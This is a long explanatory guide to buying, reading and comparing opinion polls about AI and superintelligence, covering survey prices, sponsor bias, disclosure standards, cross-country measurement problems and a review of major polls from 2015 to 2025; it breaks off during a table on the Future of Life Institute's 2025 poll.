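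In a shared survey, the client doesn't control what respondents read first. A question on superintelligence could follow another client's questions about nuclear war, so the client should ask to see whatever comes before it. A long question may also cost more than the list price. NORC's price is for a "simple, straightforward" question, and a fair one about superintelligence needs a definition and arguments from both sides. A shared survey may also leave out part of the public. Change Research's *Omnibus Polls* start at $1,500 and reach more than 1,500 people a month, but all of them are registered voters.

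The Argument, a magazine that commissions regular polls, gives $10,000 as a reasonable estimate for a whole online questionnaire of your own. SurveyMonkey charged about the same for one of the 2017 surveys. Phone interviews cost far more. Fortune (2016) reported that a top-quality national phone poll cost at least $70,000.

RAND publishes its prices for a survey with no other clients:

| Adults interviewed | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
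|---|---|---|
| 500 | $11,375 | $20,750 |
| 1,000 | $19,500 | $37,000 |
| 2,000 | $32,000 | $62,000 |

For a five-minute survey of 1,000 people, doubling the number of people adds $12,500 and doubling the length adds $17,500. A client short of money should therefore cut questions before reducing the number of people surveyed.

Research teams can sometimes buy space on a university survey instead of hiring a polling firm or running their own. *Building Robust & Inclusive Democracy*, from Tufts University's Tisch College, lists a price of $14,000 for ten minutes of a team's own questions, put to 1,000 people in the 2025 Cooperative Election Study, which YouGov conducts. That is well below RAND's price for the same length, but the questions were due in August and the data arrived the following March, and opinion on AI can change a good deal in seven months. Other university polls cover a single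 state. Penn State's *Per-Question Costs* lists $1,500 for a closed question on one such poll.

Running the survey oneself is cheapest for anything longer than a few questions. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* recommends paying participants at least $12 an hour and adds a fee of 42.857% of their pay. For a five-minute survey of 2,000 people:

- pay: 2,000 × $1 = $2,000
- fee: 0.42857 × $2,000 = $857
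- total: $2,857

Universities and non-profits pay Prolific a lower fee, which brings the total to $2,667. RAND charges $32,000 for a survey of the same length with the same number of people. A buyer who uses Prolific gives up random recruitment and has to handle the programming, weighting and screening. Prolific offers a "representative" sample at no extra charge, but the standard American version only fills quotas for age, sex and ethnicity, so it could contain far too many graduates, which the buyer would have to correct for.

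These prices aren't strictly comparable. AAPOR's *New White Paper on Survey Costs Released* (2026) notes that survey costs include far more than collecting the answers, and that organisations have no common way of defining them. For instance, YouGov charges $500 for a breakdown of the results by age, party and other groups, while NORC includes a simpler one in its price. A client comparing quotes should ask whether each covers help with the questionnaire, the weighting, the breakdowns and a written report on methods.

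The cheap and expensive options also work well together. A client could test several draft questions on 1,000 Prolific users for about $1,430 and then put the best three to NORC's panel for $3,000.

### A hobbyist's survey

One person can survey the public using a paid panel, as the blogger nablatheta did. In that survey, 6% of respondents thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea and 75% thought it was a bad one. When the question was about AI that improves itself, 12% said good and 69% said bad. Given a description of superhuman AI, 25% of respondents in mid-2025 thought it would ever be possible, and 35% thought so about half a year later.

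Some of the work was careful. When only 51% favoured a world in which everyone could live well and work on whatever they liked, the blogger didn't believe the result and tried two other wordings, which got 38% and 39%. Many paying clients would have published the first result. The post also links to the exact questions.

But readers can't check the results. The polling platform's terms forbid customers to publish results under its name unless, as far as nablatheta could tell, they buy a more expensive plan. The post therefore doesn't name the platform, and nablatheta tells readers they will have to trust that the numbers aren't made up. There is no reason to think they are, but readers have no better way to verify them than voters had with Median Strategies. The platform also vetoed some wording, so nablatheta didn't have full control of the questions even without a polling firm. Anyone who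 wants their results quoted should read the platform's terms before paying.

### Who pays for polls about AI

Many polls on AI policy have a sponsor with a stake in the answer. *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) gives four questions that the Bullfinch Group asked for Demand Progress, an American advocacy group. The first asked whether AI could soon be used dangerously, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users", and 63% of respondents said yes. Later questions, in the order shown, asked whether companies should have to prove their systems safe (76% yes) and whether respondents preferred more government oversight or faster progress (54% to 23%).

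In the last question, on legal liability, respondents chose between letting people who suffer from faulty AI advice sue the developer and having Congress protect AI companies even when their product caused unintended harm, "for instance helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon". Surprisingly, 20% still chose protection. A supporter of limited liability would probably have mentioned small companies and the cost of lawsuits, and would have got a different number.

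Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports on a poll that Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strict AI rules, released before the 2026 midterm elections. About three quarters of the more than 3,000 likely voters polled in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by AI companies' political committees. The director of Guardrails Action used the result to warn candidates against taking such money. But respondents can say this without acting on it, and few of them will look up a candidate's donors before voting.

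Groups with commercial interests commission polls too. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes one paid for by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members fear losing work to AI. The poll found that guardrails and copyright protection, both of which the coalition wants, were more popular than the belief that America must lead China in technology.

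The AI industry has plenty of money for polls. Andreessen Horowitz's founders, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and others have put $50 million into Leading the Future, a political committee that backs candidates who favour a single national approach to AI regulation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), the committee's advertisements would discuss subjects likely to resonate with voters, such as the economy and immigration, even if that meant never mentioning AI. Choosing subjects this way presumably takes a lot of polling, but the industry's side seems to have published few full toplines.

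This makes the public record of sponsored polls lopsided. If five advocacy groups all report large majorities for strict rules, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent pollsters, because each group had the same reason to publish. A group that urges caution about AI may also have funding from an AI company. For example, Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First, a committee that supports stricter oversight (not the British polling firm of the same name). Readers therefore need to know both who sponsored a poll and who funded the sponsor.

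### Polls that never appear

Selective publication means releasing the results that help and withholding the rest. Election campaigns often do this. 50+1 cites Bernie Moreno's 2024 Senate campaign, which released its good internal polls, withheld the bad ones and won Donald Trump's endorsement. In its list of AI polls, AI Impacts warns that Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities may decide whether to release a survey after seeing its results. AI Impacts raises this as a concern about their motives and doesn't accuse either of having done it.

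A sponsor who runs several identical polls and releases only the most favorable one gains little. Suppose the public splits evenly on banning superintelligence, and a group commissions five polls of 1,000 people, each with a margin of error of 3.8 points. The highest of the five will show, on average, about 52.3% for a ban. A sponsor can gain much more by asking several different questions and releasing only the most favorable result. In AIPI's July 2023 poll, support for slowing or stopping AI ranged from 49% to 82%, depending on what the question proposed. AIPI published the whole range, but a sponsor who released only the top figure would have misled the public.

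Several signs suggest that something is missing:

- The question numbers skip, or the poll is suspiciously short. Demand Progress' four questions have labels beginning with "DP" and come from something called a "Generational Survey", so Bullfinch probably asked them as part of a longer questionnaire. Nobody can tell from the document what respondents read beforehand.
- A note says that only half the sample got a question, and the other half's version doesn't appear.
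- A regular poll has a gap in its series, or the sponsor waited months to release it.
- The press release quotes one party, state or age group and leaves out the overall figure.

None of these proves anything, and questions on unrelated subjects may be missing for innocent reasons. The simplest test is to ask the sponsor whether it asked anything else about AI and whether it will publish the answers. A sponsor that wants to be believed can also post the full questionnaire before the first interview and promise to release every result.

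### AAPOR's disclosure rules

Pollsters' professional rules offer only limited help with this problem. AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards* apply only to surveys with publicly released results, and generally require pollsters to disclose the wording of only the questions whose results were released. Pollsters must also disclose an unreleased question if it could reasonably have affected the published answers. Otherwise, a sponsor can withhold an unfavorable result without breaking any rule.

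The rules are much stronger on how the pollster got the published figures. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) lists 12 things to release with the results, including the original source of funding, where the sample came from and how the pollster weighted it. The 2021 version had 11, and the new item concerns AI. A pollster who uses AI to collect or process answers must say what it did and how people checked its output. If some "respondents" are simulated, the pollster must say so and report how many were human.

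Some details need to be disclosed only on request, within 30 days, such as the figures for calculating a response rate and the number of people behind each subgroup's percentage. When a client publishes the results itself, the client has the duty to disclose. AAPOR therefore offers its members a contract clause that leaves the firm free to give its methods to anyone who asks. A buyer should be glad to sign it. AAPOR can publicly censure firms that refuse to disclose, whether or not they are members, but it cannot take a bad poll out of circulation.

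Firms can also join AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative* for free. A firm submits two reports, two committee members check that they include everything on the list, and the committee reviews two more every two years. AAPOR doesn't judge the quality of the methods, so a member can disclose everything and still use a bad sample. Membership does give a buyer some assurance that the firm will provide the information needed to judge its methods.

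AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative Update* says reviewers find incomplete descriptions of who a sample can't reach. AP-NORC describes these gaps properly in its July 2026 poll, which states that NORC's main list covers about 97% of American households and specifies which kinds of address are missing.

### A checklist, tried on one poll

Journalists use similar lists. Straight Arrow News' *Inside America's political polling problem* describes one kept for reporters by Ben Bogardus, who chairs the journalism department at Quinnipiac University. It has a dozen questions, including who paid for the poll. The list below follows AAPOR's items. A buyer can send it to firms before hiring one, and a reader can use it to check any published poll.

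The example is Human Statement's *AI Principles* (2026), a 16-page topline from a poll that tested principles for keeping people in control of AI. The right-hand column shows the information in its opening note and questions.

| Question to ask | Answer in the topline |
|---|---|
| Who paid, and who did the fieldwork? | The note names neither |
| Whose opinions does the poll cover? | Likely voters, with no explanation of who counted as likely |
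| Where did the respondents come from, and did the firm select them at random? | "Web panels", unnamed |
| How did they answer, in which languages and for what reward? | Online; no word on the rest |
| When did the interviews take place? | February 19 and 20, 2026 |
| How many people answered, and what does the margin of error allow for? | 1,004; 4.7 points, unexplained |
| Which traits did the firm weight on, and where did the targets come from? | Gender, race, education, 2024 vote and birth year; no sources |
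| How did it deal with careless or false answers? | It gave weight according to attention checks, but the note doesn't say how many people failed |
| What exactly did respondents read, and in what order? | Full wording, in order, with instructions |
| Did AI produce, collect or process any answers? | No statement (AAPOR's 2026 list came out later) |
| What limitations does the pollster acknowledge? | None in the note |

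A simple random sample of 1,004 people would have a margin of error of 3.1 points, so the stated 4.7 implies a design effect of (4.7 / 3.1)², or about 2.3. This makes the poll only about as precise as 435 random interviews. The sample must have needed heavy weighting, perhaps partly because the firm gave less weight to people who failed the attention checks. The stated margin accounts for this, unlike the 2.19 points that Demand Progress' poll gives for 2,000 adults, which is the figure for a simple random sample with no weighting.

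Human Statement's main result on superintelligence is that 69% of respondents agreed, and 9% disagreed, that its development should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, "with strong public support". The topline lists the questions in order, so a reader can see what respondents were asked beforehand. They first chose one statement from each of six pairs. The sixth pair contrasted "AI should serve people, not replace them", along with protecting children and privacy, with fast progress and few rules, and 80% chose the first. Respondents then rated the principles, under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge", on a scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. No question up to that point had defined superintelligence.

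The statement combines scientific consensus, safety and public support, so agreement could mean several things. Asking the public whether to wait for public support is also rather circular. But respondents weren't agreeing blindly, since 76% to 85% agreed with the other four principles in the first group of five, and the superintelligence principle had the largest share who weren't sure, at 24%. A fair news report could say that 69% of likely voters in an online sample agreed with a conditional prohibition after reading arguments about AI, but not that 69% of Americans want to ban superintelligence.

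## Polling in more than one country

A client who uses the same questionnaire in several countries has to go through a checklist like that for each one, because a method that gives a good sample in Canada can give a poor one in India. The answers also have to mean the same thing in every language, which is harder to check.

### National samples and online samples

Only 3% of American adults are offline, so an online poll leaves out few people. In poorer countries it can leave out most of the public. Suppose 70% of a country's internet users think AI will do more good than harm, but half of its adults are offline. The figure for all adults could then be anything from 35% to 85%.

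The best-documented early example is a survey that Google and Ipsos ran in July 2019. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reported the answers of 10,005 people in Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States, with 1,000 to 1,503 from each country. The respondents belonged to online panels, and Ipsos filled quotas for age and gender. The most common view was that AI's effect on society could be good or bad depending on what happens.

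The researchers say such panels are broadly representative where most people have access to technology, but too urban in developing countries. The Indian sample was 70% male, with an average age of 30. The questionnaire came only in English and Hindi in India and only in English in Nigeria, which left out anyone who reads only Tamil or Hausa. Ipsos weighted both samples by age, gender and education, but not by region or by whether people lived in a city. People who had never heard of AI got a much shorter questionnaire, so many of the results describe only people who had heard of it. Kelley and colleagues warn that their findings don't represent the general population, particularly in Brazil, India and Nigeria.

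Pew Research Center avoids most of this by changing its method from country to country. For *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), its contractors interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025. They phoned people in 13 countries, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and Germany, and visited them in ten, including India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. Australians answered through a randomly recruited online panel, as did most of the 5,023 Americans Pew asked about their feelings towards AI that June. The survey's methodology page (Pew Research Center, 2025) describes the samples as national unless otherwise noted.

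Respondents in India talk to an interviewer who visits them, while those in the US mostly fill in a form alone. People may be more polite about new technology when speaking to someone in person, so the safest comparisons are between countries where Pew used the same method.

Two newer surveys used cheaper samples again. Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries for Google in September and October 2025. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used the survey company Dynata to question at least 2,000 adults in each of seven countries that December.

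| Survey | Interviews | Which samples can stand for all adults? |
|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues, 2019 | 10,005 in 8 countries | None drawn at random; Australia, Canada, France, South Korea and the US come closest |
| Poushter and colleagues, 2025 | 28,333 in 24 countries, plus the US | All 25 |
| Ipsos, 2025 | About 21,000 in 21 countries | At best, those where nearly everyone is online, which excludes India |
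| Lundgren and Tallberg, 2025 | 14,239 in 7 countries | None drawn at random; quotas for age, gender and education in all seven |

"Global" percentages need even more care. GZERO Media (2026) reported a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India and Singapore. Just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years. If a pollster pools equal samples from each country without adjusting for population, Singapore counts as much as India, which has hundreds of times as many people. Pew instead gives the median country's figure, which is clearer but doesn't describe the world's population either.

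### Translating "superintelligence"

Kelley and colleagues took more care with translation than most pollsters do. A specialist agency, cApStAn, first checked the English text for terms that would be hard to translate, and the team rewrote some of them. The agency then helped write a guide for each language that set the translations of key terms and answer scales. Local translators worked from these guides, and the team sent drafts back until it was satisfied. Coders read the open-ended answers in the original languages and compared their coding, so that a category such as "worrying" meant roughly the same thing in Korean as in Portuguese.

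Preparing a survey in four languages besides English is a lot of work. The United Nations Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) covered 21 countries in 36 languages.

"Superintelligence" is harder to translate than most words. In Mandarin, the usual word for the intelligence in "artificial intelligence", *zhineng*, is also the "smart" in "smartphone", so a literal translation of "superintelligence" could suggest an advanced gadget. Answer scales can be hard to translate too. A German translator could render a "moderate" risk as *mäßig*, which is closer to "slight", or as *mittel*, which is the middle of the scale. More Germans would probably choose that answer in a poll that used *mäßig*, even if they were no more worried.

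A poll should define superintelligence, even though the Google and Ipsos survey left "AI" undefined and defining AI had made little difference to later answers in an American pilot. Far fewer people have heard of superintelligence than of AI. The pollster should translate the whole definition, have a second translator put it back into English without seeing the original, and ask a few dozen people in each country to explain it in their own words.

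### Habits of answering

Acquiescence bias is a bigger problem across countries than within one, because its strength may vary between them. Seth (2024), in *Public Perception of AI*, reported a Morning Consult poll for the manufacturer 3M, which asked 1,000 adults in each of ten countries whether they agreed with seven statements about AI. In China, 90% agreed that AI needs heavy regulation, 89% that it is a tool for solving problems, 89% that they could see themselves using it daily, and 88% that it was increasingly present in their lives. Each of these shares was the highest among the ten countries. China was also among the four countries most worried about losing jobs to AI. Chinese respondents may really hold all these views, but an inclination to agree would produce the same pattern.

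One way to avoid this problem is to compare responses to different statements within a country. In France, 51% agreed that AI is a problem-solving tool and at least 71% that it needs heavy regulation, a gap of 20 points or more. In China the gap was one point. If the habit of agreeing raises both figures in a country by about the same amount, it can't explain why the gap is so much bigger in France. However, both Chinese figures were near 90%, which left little room for a gap.

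Making people choose is better still. Lundgren and Tallberg showed respondents pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied in whether they favoured innovation or safety, gave authority to governments or companies, and were national or international. Across all seven countries, respondents chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, or roughly 56% to 44%.

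The Chinese results depended on the type of question. When asked how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, Chinese respondents showed some of the strongest support in the seven countries, as did the British and Americans. When they had to choose between proposals, their preference for safety was small enough to be due to chance. Some of the agreement may have come from a habit of agreeing with survey statements. But people can also want the state to control AI closely without wanting AI to slow down, and the Chinese respondents did prefer government authority to company authority.

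In some countries, many people avoid taking sides. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In South Korea, 61% said equally both, compared with 38% in the United States. *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, published in Social Europe, describes a survey by the pollster Mandate in which 41% to 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or didn't know. A pollster who reports only the share who are worried will make such countries look calm, though many people there may be undecided.

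In some countries the problem is that many respondents know little about AI. In India, about a quarter of Pew's respondents gave no answer to the question about concern and excitement, and fewer than half had heard even a little about AI. Yet 89% trusted India to regulate it effectively. Many of them knew nothing about AI, so most of these answers must reflect opinions of India or its government.

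### Answering freely

People living under an authoritarian government may also hide what they think. China's government has made AI a national priority, and a respondent can't be sure who will see the answers. Chinese respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment preferred national to international regulation and public to private authority, which is close to official policy. They may have been sincere, cautious or both. Pew's 25-country survey doesn't help settle this because it didn't include China.

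A pollster can protect respondents with a list experiment:

1. A random half of the sample reads four harmless statements and reports only how many they agree with.
2. The other half reads the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "Our country should stop trying to build superintelligence."
3. If the first half agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second half with 2.4, about 40% agree with the sensitive one.

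No individual reveals which statements they agreed with, but the estimate is less precise. If people's counts typically vary by about one statement, 1,000 respondents in each half give a margin of error of about 9 points. A Chinese firm might also refuse to ask the question.

### Polls on superintelligence outside the United States

Britain has the most direct evidence. Much of it comes from YouGov polls commissioned by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) gives the results of the first poll, and its *2025 Poll Results* (2025) gives the results of a later one. Public First asked a different question in 2024.

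| Pollster and dates | Sample | Position described | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI, October 18–19, 2023 | British voters | Public policy should prevent superintelligent AI from emerging | 60% |
| Public First, 2024 | UK adults | Trying to create a superintelligence is a good idea | 21% |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 16–17, 2025 | 2,344 UK adults | Prohibit AI that could become smarter than humans | 60% |
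| Same poll | Same sample | Halt the quick development of superintelligence | 73% |

The samples are probably as good as YouGov's usual ones. The wording is the weak point, because ControlAI's 2025 summary paraphrases the questions and omits the shares who were opposed or undecided. "Halt the quick development" could mean stopping work on superintelligence or only slowing it down, which may be why support for it was 13 points higher than for a prohibition. The two results of 60%, 15 months apart, came from different questions, so they don't show that opinion held steady.

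People could be undecided in Public First's poll, so its 21% doesn't mean that 79% were opposed. In the same poll, 40% hadn't known that leading AI labs were trying to build superintelligence. Together, the polls make it likely that more Britons oppose building it than favour it, but they don't show that a majority wants a legal ban after hearing both sides.

YouGov also polled 1,287 UK adults in December 2025. It found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually become a threat to humanity, but only 29% were very concerned.

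The evidence for the European Union is less direct. Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico on September 13–15, 2026, when warnings about extinction were in the news. Three of the countries were EU members (France, Germany and Spain), and the others were Britain, Canada and the United States. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian news report, respondents chose between pausing further development to reduce the risks, because AI is already good enough, and continuing it because of its significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain.

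About half of respondents wanted a pause, although Digi24 describes them as a majority. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report, gives more precise figures of 45.1% to 50.8%, with a stated margin of 2.2 points that doesn't allow for weighting. In each country, between 30.6% and 39.8% wanted to continue. The question had the strength of giving a reason for each side, but it had no suitable answer for someone who wants a pause and also thinks today's AI is far from good enough.

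In each country, between 55% and 65% of respondents saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity. On average, about 26% chose "moderate" and 12% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. The pause question covered more powerful AI in general, so it doesn't measure how many Germans or Spaniards would accept superintelligent AI.

The closest evidence from China is even weaker. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 2,036 people there, but they asked about AI in workplaces, policing and war, so we can't infer from their results whether the Chinese public wants superintelligence.

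### Are Asian publics more favourable to AI?

Pollsters have reported for years that Asians like AI more than Westerners do. Kelley and colleagues cite the 2019 World Risk Poll, which found the same pattern. Pew's national samples are the best recent test:

| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Excited, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 58% |
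| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 46% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 36% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 30% |
| Sweden | 31% | 45% | 22% | 42% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 37% |
| France | 35% | 49% | 15% | 30% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 25% |
| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% | 21% |
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 17% |

Pew averaged about 1,180 interviews per country outside the United States. With a typical design effect, results from two countries need to differ by about 5 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

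Pew phoned people in both South Korea and Britain, so the survey method can't explain why Britons were more than twice as likely as South Koreans to be mainly concerned. A preference for the middle answer doesn't explain it either, because South Koreans who took a side leaned towards excitement. But Japan's results are almost identical to Germany's, and Indonesia's are close to France's. India's low level of concern is partly due to people not answering, and Indians were no more likely than Japanese people to be mainly excited.

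Western countries also differ from one another. YouGov's *English-speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans* reports a nine-country poll in which people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States were consistently more negative about AI than people in five Western European countries. Pew's figures mostly agree, though 50% of Italians were mainly concerned, the same share as in the United States. The evidence therefore better supports a narrower claim, that people in several Asian countries worry less about AI than people in English-speaking countries do. Calling them enthusiastic goes too far, since mainly excited people were not the largest group in any of Pew's 25 countries.

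Online polls probably exaggerate the enthusiasm. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, found that people who are online less often tend to be more concerned. In Greece, 52% of this group were mainly concerned, compared with 20% of people who are online almost constantly. An online panel in a poorer country is likely to have too many people who are almost constantly online. Kelley and colleagues also advise caution about Indian optimism, because respondents on Indian panels are known in the industry for giving answers they think will please.

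China's reputation for enthusiasm about AI comes from weaker samples. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment suggests that Chinese and Indian respondents care less about putting safety before innovation, and a habit of agreeing can't explain this result because respondents chose between two proposals. But they also found that well-educated people with high incomes and professional jobs had a weaker preference for safety than others. If Dynata's panels in China and India contain too many such people, that would explain part of the difference. Quotas on education reduce that risk, but they don't cover income or occupation.

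A client can't tell from any of this whether Asians would be more willing than Westerners to accept superintelligence, because people can welcome AI in daily life and still oppose building something they couldn't control. The client could find out by phoning random samples of people in South Korea, Japan, Germany and Britain in the same week and asking them all the same question, with opposing answers to choose between.

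## The main polls on superintelligence from 2015 to 2025

American pollsters were asking whether AI threatens humanity by 2015, eight years before ControlAI's first poll in Britain. Since then they have asked about AI as capable as people, AI smarter than people and AI far more capable than the best experts. Three of their polls found opposition of 63%, 63% and 64%, but the questions differed, so the similar figures don't show a settled national view.

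### Monmouth's phone polls, 2015 and 2023

The Monmouth University Poll asked 1,005 adults by phone between March 30 and April 2, 2015, how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". The Monmouth University Poll (2023) asked 805 adults the same question between January 26 and 30, two months after the release of ChatGPT.

| | 2015 | 2023 |
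|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 16% | 25% |
| Somewhat worried | 28% | 30% |
| Not too worried | 28% | 28% |
| Not at all worried | 27% | 16% |
| AI would do more harm than good | 42% | 41% |
| Had heard "a lot" about recent developments in AI | 12% | 35% |

The share who were at least somewhat worried rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in 2023, mostly because more people were very worried. The stated margins of error are 3.1 points for 2015 and 5.7 points for 2023, but only the 2023 figure allows for weighting. Even if the 2015 sample needed as much weighting as the 2023 one, chance would explain a gap of less than 8 points, which is smaller than the 11-point rise.

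The 2015 and 2023 samples differed somewhat. Landlines accounted for 70% of the interviews in 2015 and 35% in 2023. The 2023 sample also included 152 people from a commercial list and 84 who had taken part in earlier Monmouth polls, and people willing to be interviewed repeatedly may follow the news more closely than others.

The questionnaire had changed too. In 2023 interviewers first asked about ChatGPT, news articles written by AI, students cheating with AI, and whether AI needs a regulator like the one for drugs. Thinking about these topics first may make people more likely to call AI a threat. Three questions asked before the new ones, about AI's effect on society, jobs and quality of life, got almost the same answers as in 2015. The new questions could explain why only the level of worry rose, but so could a greater fear of extinction and nothing else. Opinions on robotic nurses and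 on AI in nuclear plants also hardly changed, even though those questions came after the ones on ChatGPT, so the new questions can't have turned people against AI in general. The rise in worry is probably real, but it may be smaller than 11 points.

Greater awareness of AI is unlikely to have caused the change in worry. The share of people who had heard a lot about AI almost tripled, but in both years Monmouth found that they were about as worried as people who had heard little.

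Pollsters asked whether AI would do more good or harm as early as 1987, when the firm Cambridge Reports found that 39% of Americans expected more harm than good, 20% expected more good than harm, and 29% expected equal amounts. By 2023 the share expecting more harm had barely changed, but the share expecting more good had fallen to 9%. The share expecting equal amounts had risen to 46%, partly because fewer people gave no answer.

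The main weakness of both polls as evidence of public views on superintelligence is their definition of AI. Interviewers described AI as the ability of machines to carry out thought processes "similar to humans". They didn't ask about machines far beyond human ability, or whether anyone should build them.

### Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 2018

The Oxford researchers Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked about building machines less capable than superintelligence. In 2018, YouGov interviewed members of its opt-in panel for them and used matching to select a sample of 2,000 adults from those interviews. Respondents read the definition of high-level machine intelligence (a machine better than the median person at almost every economically relevant task), estimated when it would exist, and then answered the question "How much do you support or oppose the development of high-level machine intelligence?"

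According to GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*, 8% of respondents strongly supported developing a machine that could do most people's jobs, 24% somewhat supported it, 16% somewhat opposed it and 11% strongly opposed it. The totals, calculated before rounding, were 31% in favour and 27% against, too close to give either side a clear lead. Another 29% were neutral and 12% didn't know. Zhang and Dafoe had also asked about developing AI in general, which 41% supported and 22% opposed. Respondents therefore distinguished between the two, but not sharply.

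Zhang and Dafoe then asked what effect high-level machine intelligence would have on humanity in the long run. About 27% expected it to be good, including 5% who chose "extremely good", and 34% expected it to be bad, including 12% who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". People usually quote the 12%, but it would include those who foresaw a dictatorship or permanent mass unemployment as well as those who expected extinction. It also doesn't conflict with Monmouth's 44%, since people can worry about something without expecting it to happen.

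The survey's main limitation as evidence on superintelligence is that its definition matches what many people would call human-level AI. GovAI's chapter on these results, *High-level machine intelligence*, acknowledges this in a footnote. Some respondents may also have misjudged how close such AI was. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that it would exist by 2028, whereas AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had given a 50% chance by 2061. Experts have since moved much closer to the public's view, but it's hard to know whether the public had foreseen rapid progress or had overestimated the AI of 2018.

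### The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey, from 2021

The Sentience Institute, the think tank behind the slaughterhouse polls, has run its survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) since 2021. It questioned 3,500 Americans in one wave that year and two in 2023. Most of the questions are about whether AI could have feelings and how people should treat it if it does, but in 2023 the institute also asked about bans. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives these levels of support:

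| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Ban artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans | 63% |
| Ban, worldwide, data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans | 64% |
| Ban, worldwide, the development of sentient AI | 70% |
| Ban, worldwide, the development of humans enhanced with AI | 71% |
| Ban, worldwide, the development of robot-human hybrids | 72% |

Support for these bans is much higher than Public First found in March 2023, when 24% called a ban on new AI research a good idea. The proposals were different, since someone can want companies to stop short of superhuman machines and still want research on better medical software. But the support was suspiciously even, with all five results within nine points of each other for bans on things as different as data centres and robot-human hybrids.

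Another result from the same survey suggests that some people agreed with whatever they were asked. When the institute asked about support for government regulation that slows AI down, 71% supported it. When it asked about opposition, 37% opposed it. The two figures add up to 108%, so for at least 8 people in 100 the answer depended on whether the question asked about support or opposition. If the bias was equal in both directions, each figure is at least 4 points too high. Taking 4 points off the 63% support for the ban still leaves a majority of 59%.

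"Smarter than humans" is also a weaker description than "far beyond the best humans". Many respondents in other polls thought ChatGPT was already about as smart as a person, so some respondents in this one may have pictured a slightly better chatbot. Others may have pictured a conscious robot after answering a series of questions about sentience.

AIMS could become the most useful series on this subject because the institute repeats it. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the institute ran another wave and a supplement in 2025, and has studied how trust in government and in AI companies relates to support for bans. The summary gives no newer figure for the ban on smarter-than-human AI, so the 63% figure is from 2023. Pauketat calls the survey nationally representative, which readers can check in each wave's methods.

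### The AI Policy Institute's poll, September 2023

In July 2023, a poll by the think tank AIPI found support for slowing AI ranging from 49% to 82%. YouGov then polled 1,118 voters online for AIPI between September 2 and 6. In that poll, 63% agreed that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know. Among those who took a side, about 80% agreed.

The result became known through news reports. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* describes the topic as whether regulation should have the goal of "delaying super intelligence", but reports the answer as support for actively preventing it. A person who wants ten more years of safety research would support delay but might reject prevention. Anyone quoting the 63% should first check the exact wording in AIPI's topline.

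PC Gamer also equates superintelligence with artificial general intelligence, a term many people use for AI at about human level, and its headline refers to the voters polled as "Americans". The poll's 1,118 interviews are enough for a national figure, although the article warns that the sample was small.

The sponsor is a bigger concern. AIPI's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, the press release for the poll, says AIPI exists mainly to show that the public's worries about AI are justified and that people want politicians to regulate it. An organisation with that mission wants a particular result before YouGov interviews anyone. The release focuses on liability and on keeping powerful models away from bad actors, and doesn't mention the superintelligence question. AIPI did publish its toplines and crosstabs, so readers could check the questions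 the release left out.

### The Future of Life Institute's poll, autumn 2025

Bryson Gillette conducted the best-known and most detailed poll of the period, questioning 2,000 adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025. The Future of Life Institute published the results two weeks later. The main finding was that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built.

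Respondents chose from a range of positions on how people should develop superhuman AI. The shares below combine the firm's figures with the institute's:

| Position on superhuman AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | about 34% |
| Answers that the firm classed as "ambiguous" | 16% |
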